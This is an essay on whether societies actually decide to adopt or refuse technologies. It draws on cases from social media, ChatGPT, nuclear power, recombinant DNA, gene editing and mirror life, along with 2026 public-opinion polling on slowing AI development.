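Social media spread openly. Facebook introduced its News Feed, a stream of updates about a user's friends, in September 2006. Within days, hundreds of thousands of users had joined groups protesting against it. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder, apologised and added privacy controls but kept the feed. By the autumn of 2012, Facebook had a billion monthly users. In 2016, Twitter and Instagram, which had shown posts in chronological order, began ranking them by what each user was likely to find interesting.

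Research on the effects came much later. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin published a study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which got access at different times between 2004 and 2006. Using surveys from before and after, they found that students' mental health worsened when Facebook arrived. The surveys dated from 2000 to 2008, so somebody could have done much of this work while Facebook was still small. This supports Winner more than Collingridge, because the evidence was available early but few people were looking for it.

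Governments acted later still. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal research in 2021 that included evidence of harm to some teenage girls. In May 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for children. Australia's parliament passed a law in November 2024 requiring platforms to keep out children under 16. It took effect in December 2025, nineteen years after Facebook launched the News Feed. The committee that examined the bill gave the public about a day to comment. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager.

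The first condition was missing because people saw a website for keeping up with friends and had no reason to think that society might need to approve a ranked feed. No regulator had to give permission either, although legislatures could have created one at any time.

Facebook did let users vote on some changes to its rules from 2009, but a vote was binding only if 30% of users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88% opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. A binding result required about 300 million voters, so the company went ahead. The threshold was so high that users had almost no chance of deciding the outcome.

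### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview" on 30 November 2022. Its model was a refined version of technology that had been available to developers for months, and the company was already preparing a stronger model, GPT-4. The main change was that anyone could now talk to the model easily and for free. The Atlantic later reported that some staff had bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

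Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT was released, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the release on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after she left, replied that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available. Executives might therefore have thought the release too minor to mention, but this does not contradict Toner's account.

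Telling the board would probably have changed little. If the people who made ChatGPT expected 100,000 users at most, the directors had no reason to expect more, and they would most likely have approved a modest experiment. This is a very clear example of the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, because OpenAI's staff had tested the model for months and knew what it could do, but they did not know how the world would respond.

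A refusal by OpenAI to release ChatGPT would not have bound other companies. Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, that it had not opened to the general public. Anthropic has written that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Both companies launched chatbots within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Their restraint had delayed their own products but had not stopped the technology, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

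So the fourth condition was missing, and the first was met for the model's abilities but not for its effects. The third was missing in practice, because no public body had to approve the release and the board did not know about it, so could not refuse it. The public took part only by signing up. Hardly anyone thought of this as a choice about whether to speed up the race to human-level AI, but it sped up the race because rivals and investors responded to the demand that ChatGPT revealed.

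### Many small choices

Someone could object that this defines a decision too narrowly, since a hundred million people chose to try ChatGPT. On this view, a society decides through millions of purchases and through the regulators and courts that deal with problems as they appear, and a single society-wide debate would be a worse way to choose because it would take place before anyone knew much about the technology's effects.

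Buyers can decide whether a technology succeeds. Maas notes that in the early 1900s electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars. Electric cars lost that share partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. American buyers helped decide the outcome, even though no official chose the petrol engine.

Societies also often regulate a technology after it has spread. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how advocates of regulation lose the first dispute or two and then gain ground. The harm becomes harder to deny as the industry grows, and engineers improve the remedies until it is harder to call them unaffordable. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up, but over several decades rich democracies have reduced many kinds of pollution while their economies grew. The European Union moved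 faster than that on AI. Its first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, said little about general-purpose models, but legislators added rules for them after ChatGPT appeared, and these began to apply in August 2025.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that when a technology arrives without a decision, the outcome is final. It is less convincing as an account of how a society decides, because a purchase reflects only what the buyer knows and cares about. Rosner and Markowitz reproduce a 1927 advertisement for Ethyl petrol that never mentions lead. Drivers chose the petrol for a smoother engine, and the children who breathed the exhaust had no part in that choice.

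Even well-informed buyers can end up with something they would collectively reject. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and other economists asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok for four weeks. On average, they wanted about $59 if other students kept using it, but they would have paid about $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Staying made sense for each student while the others stayed, so counting users would have made the app look strongly supported even though many of them wished it did not exist. A company that adopts AI because its competitors have done so may be in the same position.

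How well correction works also depends on the kind of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies manage risks best when they already understand how the harm happens, or when a few competent organisations run the technology and can build in several layers of safety, as in civil aviation. They do worst with new kinds of harm, harm that depends on how people respond, and broad capabilities that are hard to define. Social media poses the second of these problems, and human-level AI could pose all three. At present, only a few companies can build the most capable models, an advantage AI shares with aviation. That advantage would shrink as capable models became free to download.

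Leaded petrol should have been an easy case by these standards, because the poison was familiar and a handful of companies made the additive. It still took 98 years to remove, and removing it did not restore anyone's lost IQ points. Late correction can adequately replace an early decision only if the harm can be undone or is small enough to bear until somebody acts, and only if the alternatives still exist. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI last year could hire them back, but after twenty years there might be few trained accountants left to hire. Collingridge hoped to prevent this kind of dependence by keeping options open.

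## Technologies that were debated and then refused or delayed

Unlike leaded petrol and ChatGPT, which arrived without a decision, some technologies have never arrived. Many of these are missing only because few people wanted them, so they are weak evidence of whether a society can turn down something tempting. The useful cases are those in which someone stood to gain from a technology and went without it.

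### Three resisted temptations

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. This criterion excludes products that failed in the market. It also excludes builders who stop because they fear for their own lives, so in one respect it is stricter than the case of AI requires. If human-level AI could kill the people who build it, as Grace argues, they also have a selfish reason to stop.

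Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the group. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what people went without:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
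| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 |

Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. Until 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning atmospheric chemist, wrote in its favour, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Opponents had more success in stopping outdoor experiments. Researchers proposed two between 2010 and 2023, and neither took place. Governments are unwilling to use a method that hasn't been tested outdoors, and one argument against testing is that the method hasn't been shown to be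 safe.

Solar geoengineering looks more delayed than refused, and the delay may be ending. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the start-up hopes to sell its particles to governments. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, describes states and companies pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage while the rules lag behind. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, wrote on 3 December that the world had still not decided whether to use the technology. Some American states have banned it, but legislatures can refuse a technology for bad reasons, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* objects to such bans.

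Nuclear power had different outcomes in different countries. The French government held no public or parliamentary debate before announcing its plan to run the country mainly on nuclear electricity, and reactors came to supply 70% of French power. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and builders then started almost no new ones for decades.

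No voter or legislature chose outright to have so few nuclear plants in America. To estimate what the country lost as a result, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear plants replaced coal in a fifth of American electricity generation, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Under better rules, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal also kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would prevent around 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money but would still prevent about 2,000 deaths a year.

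The third case is the challenge trial, in which doctors give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then expose them to the disease on purpose. Such a trial can show within two months whether the vaccine works. Congress created ethics review boards in 1974, after a series of scandals over research on people who had not consented. A board gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly any credit if a vaccine arrives early. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials, but scientists ran one only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

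AI Impacts estimates that faster trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. It calculates that this would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 lives in the United States if it spreads American deaths evenly over the pandemic, but 20,000 if it compares the death tolls before and after vaccination began. The ethics boards have slowed challenge trials but not stopped them. PharmaVoice reports that about 30 begin each year, or 2% of trials in infectious disease.

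In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa thinks norms can hold back a valuable technology, particularly when regulators can enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. He adds that keeping a technology out of use also slows its development, because engineers learn by building, and that restraint seems to work best when the people who judge safety do not share in the profits.

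He also identifies the study's main weakness, which is that nobody could have captured most of the value in the table. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions to the world, but AI Impacts puts the net gain to a large country at about $10 billion a year. Few others are tempted to try it. Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to seize control of the climate. By contrast, a company that builds a better AI model can charge for it right away.

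### Abandoned plans that few people remember

Matthijs Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog includes more cases because he counts restraint whatever the motive. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons designed to spread "death dust".

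Maas thinks people forget abandoned projects and misread the ones they do hear of. They tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked, and that the government would have raced to build it if it could have worked. Sometimes they are right. Maas accepts that some sponsors stopped because they thought a project was unworkable or too expensive, and that others stopped because they quarrelled among themselves. He finds only a few cases in which worries about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure seem to have been decisive.

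His most impressive evidence is still that states abandoned most nuclear weapons programmes. South Africa even built six bombs, then dismantled them. But nine states have nuclear weapons despite this restraint. The same restraint would protect much less against a technology that is dangerous as soon as one builder succeeds.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, the precedent Joy relied on, but secretly kept developing them. Heninger acknowledges this in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), where he argues that ordinary regulation could stop AI progress for decades without a world government or a police state. Most of his historical examples are pauses of about 50 years.

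### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

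In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria genes for toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have combined DNA from animal viruses with DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signers had no power to enforce the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

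About 150 people met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide what to do next. Most were molecular biologists judging the risks of their own field. A few lawyers spoke and some journalists attended, but the organisers invited nobody to represent laboratory technicians, environmental groups or the public. They also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

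The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for instance by using bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, but they advised against a few experiments. The general halt had lasted seven months. According to ORF Middle East, the conference influenced both the American rules on recombinant DNA and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories use worldwide. Officials relaxed the American rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Boyer had meanwhile co-founded Genentech, and by 1978 its scientists and their partners had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

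Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can stop early, together and without a treaty, even when their careers would benefit from continuing. But they gave up very little, because everyone expected the work to resume. No one there asked whether society wanted genetic engineering.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, came closer to asking that question. When Harvard University planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments in 1976, the city council held public hearings and suspended such work. It appointed a panel of residents that included nurses, an engineer and the head of a heating-oil firm. After hearing evidence for months, the panel unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. People without training in the field had made a decision that the city's universities had to obey, but it did not apply to laboratories in neighboring towns.

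### Zwentendorf

Austrian voters rejected nuclear power in 1978, after their country had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. Opposition had grown during construction, and Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum for 5 November, expecting to win. Voters decided against the plant by 50.5%, a margin of about 30,000 in 3.2 million votes, and it never started operating. Parliament soon banned nuclear power unless another referendum approved it, and in 1999 it wrote a ban into constitutional law.

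The vote was also partly about Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Some conservatives who had no objection to nuclear power probably voted against it to get rid of him. He stayed, and his party increased its majority six months later. A different or more tactful chancellor might well have won the vote. But the refusal remained in place after those circumstances had passed, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 made it much harder to reverse.

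Austrians refused a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, which Collingridge's dilemma suggests should be almost impossible. They could do so partly because they had alternatives, including plentiful hydropower. They also built a coal-fired station nearby. Refusing the nuclear station looked safer, but it may have caused deaths. Zwentendorf could have produced about 5 terawatt-hours a year, and if coal had supplied all of that, AI Impacts' figure of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour would imply roughly 120 deaths a year.

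This case meets most of the conditions for a decision by society. Everyone knew what the plant was, there was time to debate it, and the people who would live with the result were the ones who voted. But their vote applied only in Austria. When a Czech plant at Temelín started up in 2000, Austrians protested but could not stop it.

A country could refuse to switch on a human-level AI that one of its companies had built, as Austria did with a finished reactor. Refusing that late would be risky with AI because anyone who obtained the finished model's files could run it elsewhere, whereas an unused reactor is harmless and thieves cannot copy it.

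### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Within weeks President Bill Clinton had barred federal funding for cloning people, and many countries later banned the practice. Governments at the United Nations all opposed cloning babies but disagreed about cloning embryos for research, so they failed to agree on a treaty and settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005. The United States still has no federal law against cloning a person, yet nobody is known to have done it.

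Moral revulsion partly explains why nobody has cloned a human, but demand was also weak. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so trying the same thing with people would have meant many miscarriages and probably sick children. Infertile couples had better options, and hardly anyone would make money from human clones. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which makes it harder to argue that biology alone has prevented human cloning.

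Editing an embryo's genes in a way that the resulting person can pass on could have a larger market. The organisers of an international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy this way until scientists understood the risks and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several American scientists had known about his plans, but none warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

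Most scientists condemned him, and the norm against heritable editing survived. Berg was among 18 researchers who called for a moratorium on it in 2019. In a 2020 survey of national policies, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it and none that explicitly allowed it.

At the start of 2026, those laws still backed the norm, but it was under more commercial pressure. In 2025, while three scientific societies were calling for a ten-year moratorium, investors were funding companies that hoped to edit embryos. In November, The Wall Street Journal reported that one of these companies, Preventive, had raised $30 million and that its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI. The company said it would first establish whether the technique could be safe. If it is safe and parents are willing to pay for it, whether companies go ahead will show how much of the restraint so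 far was moral rather than practical.

When He Jiankui broke the norm against creating gene-edited babies, the risk fell on three children, and the rest of the world could respond afterwards. Korzekwa worries that AI may leave less room for such failures. Two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one, but a single very powerful AI system might endanger everybody. If so, restraint as successful as that over nuclear power would not be enough.

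### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), living things use almost exclusively left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems might fail to fight it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might fail to infect it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops.

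Nobody can make a mirror organism yet. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that this is ten to 30 years away. But according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 38 scientists called on 12 December 2024 for nobody to try to make one, and published a supporting 299-page technical report. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that some of them had worked towards mirror life before changing their minds, and that they believed nobody was still pursuing it.

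Institutions responded quickly to the danger of mirror organisms, even though it was far off. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and the US National Academies held a workshop on the risks, benefits and possible rules. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two research funders said they would not pay for work to create mirror organisms.

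In 2026 the White House barred federal funding for seven kinds of dangerous biological research, including mirror life. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for new federal life-science grants for five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work, and no government has yet banned mirror life by law. The policy also kept 40 suspended projects on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Even some scientists who favour tighter control think its wording is too vague.

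Researchers have not yet agreed on where to stop. Mirror versions of single molecules could make long-lasting drugs, which few people want to give up. The argument is mostly about the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) quotes Sebastian Oehm, whose company studies mirror molecules, warning against drawing the line just short of disaster, where even a small breach would put the world at risk. The chemist David Perrin doubts the danger. He points to animal studies in which small mirror molecules provoked strong immune responses, and to common antibiotics that should also work on mirror bacteria.

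People are arguing about whether to build mirror bacteria while they can still stop. It helps that they would lose little by stopping. "Mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous," Oehm says. *biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay from the time, stresses that the field was small and poorly funded even before the warning. The public has played little part so far. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) observes that government agencies in the United States, China and Europe paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk have been associated with the more recent warnings.

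### Refusal, delay and weak demand

These cases differ in how long people held back, where they did so, and how badly anyone wanted the technology:

| Technology | Where people held back | For how long | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Worldwide | Seven months | Strong |
| Nuclear power | Austria | 48 years so far | Strong |
| Human cloning | Worldwide | Nearly 30 years so far | Weak |
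| Heritable gene editing | Worldwide, with one known breach | 11 years since the 2015 summit | Weak, but growing |
| Mirror bacteria | Worldwide | Two years since the warning | Very weak |

Refusing human-level AI would require worldwide, lasting restraint despite strong demand, and none of the five cases shows that. Where demand was strong, restraint was either brief or limited to one country. Five hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that lists of unbuilt technologies make refusal look easier than it is.

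The best counterexample is probably CFCs, chemicals that companies sold in huge quantities for refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Governments phased them out almost everywhere under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which two speakers at the GESDA meeting cited as an agreement that lasted because nearly everyone gained from it. However, CFCs were already in use, and manufacturers could replace them with other chemicals that did much the same job. Human-level AI has no such ready substitute, unless the narrower systems that Grace favours turn out to perform most of the same tasks.

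### Whether the cases transfer to AI

In 2022, Maas judged that AI largely lacked the features that had helped restrain past technologies, and AI has changed since then. One of those features is a long period of development with an uncertain payoff. AI had this feature in the 1990s, when DARPA gave up on thinking machines, but frontier developers now release stronger models several times a year. They can still misjudge the next model's value, but they no longer have to fund decades of research before finding out.

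Past technologies were also easier to refuse or delay when unfinished versions made no profit. A half-finished hydrogen bomb earns nothing, and a sponsor who has doubts can stop funding it. Each step towards human-level AI, by contrast, is a product. Customers pay for the current model, their money helps to build the next one, and developers use the current model for part of the research.

A single institution often controlled a technology that was later abandoned, so one committee or minister could end it. AI has many developers. Six American companies signed the White House accord in September 2026, several Chinese companies are not far behind them technically, and anyone can download open-weight models. If one developer stopped, its staff could find similar work elsewhere within weeks.

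Of the features of refused technologies, public aversion is the one AI comes closest to having. Unions, churches and politicians of both American parties have called for limits on superintelligence. However, many people who distrust AI use it every day, whereas Italians who voted against nuclear power did not use reactors directly in their own work.

The supply of advanced chips, however, makes human-level AI easier to slow. Heninger notes that at several stages of the supply chain, only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips. Because the many groups that want to build human-level AI depend on a few suppliers, a handful of governments could slow them all at once. Opponents of geoengineering had no similar way to slow it, since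 aircraft and sulphur are easy to buy.

Chips are harder to police than reactors. Korzekwa points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, while a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware. Heninger expects that progress to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere. His argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because AI systems do so much more of the research and existing models would still be available during a pause.

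Control of chips also weakens over time, because every chip already sold stays in use and China is working to make its own. So far the United States has used that control mainly to hold China back while its own companies build as fast as they can. The same export controls could enforce a shared limit, but the governments behind them would have to be willing to stop, as the people in charge were in Austria, in Cambridge and among the scientists at Asilomar.

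## Whether public opinion becomes a decision

Governments might become willing to stop if their voters insisted on it. Most Americans say that AI is developing too fast, and in November 2026 they elected a Congress whose leading members promise to regulate it. But people can dislike the pace of a technology without deciding anything about it. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the present debate over AI's role in society from a larger debate, which it describes as still looming, over whether humanity should try to prevent AGI. Most of the AI issues Americans voted on a year later belonged to the first debate.

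### What people tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, the public's main reason for wanting limits. Slightly fewer than half said the same about Trump's main reason for refusing limits, competition with China.

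A second survey found a similar result. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February. Pew also let people answer "not sure", and the 16% who did seem to be mostly people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow. The party gap is less stable. YouGov (2026) found 66% of Republicans saying "too quickly" around the start of June, 12 points more than AP-NORC found in September. Trump's resistance to a slowdown may have changed some of his supporters' minds, but the pollsters' different methods could also explain a difference of that size.

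None of these questions was about whether anyone should build human-level AI. The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement on Superintelligence came closer. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the poll, which surveyed 2,000 American adults in the week to 5 October 2025. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" (in effect, superintelligence), along with supporters' expectations of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% then said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe.

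The answers were only a little milder for "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled professionals and so exceeds the usual standard for human-level AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% of respondents answered "never" and 40% wanted a halt until it is proven safe and controllable. Yet 75% expected companies to develop expert-level AI and 67% expected them to develop superhuman AI, so a large part of the public objects to something it expects to happen.

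British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov questioned 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans". But opinion in Britain and the United States is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median was 34%. A worldwide refusal would need the agreement of many publics that are less worried than Americans are.

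### How wording changes the answer

Some poll questions are worded in a way that favors one answer. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans wanted businesses to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Hardly anyone would object to getting it right, so the figure is weak evidence of what people think about speed. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development that managed risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. This result is more informative because the question mentioned a drawback of going slowly, although "careful" is still more appealing than "rapid".

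People also tend to agree with whatever a pollster proposes. Bryson Gillette asked respondents to rate several policies separately. Among those who knew least about AI, an immediate pause was the second most popular policy, but 39% of the same group supported unrestricted development. Nearly three-quarters of the whole sample backed slow, heavily regulated development. The tendency to agree probably doesn't explain all of that support, but it makes the exact percentages less reliable than the general direction.

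Campaigners can stretch a result further. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. In the poll, 5% said companies should develop the technology as quickly as possible. Tegmark's 95% is everyone else, including people content to leave superhuman AI to normal business and people with no clear view.

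Support for a pause might also shrink if pollsters mentioned its drawbacks, as it did for data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Pausing AI could delay a cure for a disease. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 83% of respondents thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but the pollsters didn't ask how many years they would wait.

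### How much voters care

When voters have to choose one issue, hardly any choose AI. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts named it as the top priority for Congress. In October, 3% told NBC News that AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, adds that Buchanan's respondents nonetheless ranked AI companies and data centres with health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

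Many more voters cite AI when they can name as many issues as they like. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Both results can be true, since a voter may care about AI but care more about the price of groceries. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue. Politicians respond to both kinds of concern, but they fear voters who would change sides over an issue much more than voters who merely have a view on it.

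Voters who wanted slower AI also had no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one were almost evenly divided. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 59% who had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

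### Citizens with time and evidence

A person answering a poll spends perhaps a minute on a question that experts have argued about for decades. Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls try to fix this by choosing ordinary people more or less at random, giving them evidence, and letting them talk before they answer. Organisers have held several on AI:

| Body | Who took part | What they considered |
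|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, run with Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people who followed events around the government's AI safety summit | How to govern AI |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people over three weekends | What the European Union should do about AI |

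Participants in Meta's forum were willing to let chatbots act like people and draw on past conversations, provided that users knew. The British panel wanted a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. But none of the three groups had to say whether anyone should build human-level AI. In 2023, roughly 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, write principles for a chatbot. They didn't have to answer that question either. They proposed and voted on rules for a model that Anthropic was going to train anyway.

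Pollsters have asked people whether to build superhuman AI but given them only minutes to think, while the organisers of these longer exercises assumed that companies would build it. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify this gap in a theoretical paper, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They list the stages of an AI project at which the public could have a say, the earliest being whether to develop the system for a given purpose at all. They accept that the best answer to a problem may involve no technology. The paper offers ways to combine people's preferences at each stage but gives no example of a public that has used them to refuse a system.

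Nobody knows what an assembly on AGI would recommend. Its members might become more worried as they learned more, or they might decide that the medical benefits justified the risk. Bryson Gillette's respondents who knew most about existing AI were both keener than others on curing diseases and more alarmed by the risks. But people who already follow a subject differ from people who have just studied it.

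### GM Nation?

In 2003, the British government sponsored a national debate called "GM Nation?" on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. An independent board ran the debate that summer, with more than 600 meetings, most of them organised locally. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half of them said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances.

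People who attend meetings about GM crops tend to have strong feelings about them, so the board also recruited 77 people who had taken no part in the argument. They met in small groups, spent two weeks reading and asking questions, and met again. They started out less hostile than the people at the meetings, and as they learned more, they saw more possible benefits but also worried more about the risks. Academics who evaluated the debate commissioned a separate survey of about 1,400 people, which found more opposition than support for GM food but also a large undecided group. The people at the meetings therefore felt more strongly than the general public, but both groups leaned against GM food.

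The government had promised only to listen to the public. In March 2004 it announced that it would judge each crop separately. It opposed growing GM beet and oilseed rape because field trials had shown harm to wildlife, and it approved one kind of GM maize with conditions. A few weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. No farmer in Britain has grown a GM crop commercially since, although a 2023 law opened the way for gene-edited crops in England.

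The "GM Nation?" debate probably made ministers more cautious, but other pressures did much to discourage the planting of GM crops. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own brands because customers might shop elsewhere, which left farmers with little reason to grow the crops. Enough shoppers refused GM food to influence what was sold, but someone who refuses to use a chatbot has no such effect on the laboratory training the next one, because businesses and hundreds of millions of other users will still pay for it. A public debate on AI modelled on "GM Nation?" would therefore need more legal force than the original had.

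### What the midterms decided

American voters made binding decisions in November 2026, but about data centres rather than human-level AI. Mills counts 41 local ballot contests, in which voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, though Reason, writing the day after the vote, counted two wins. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas.

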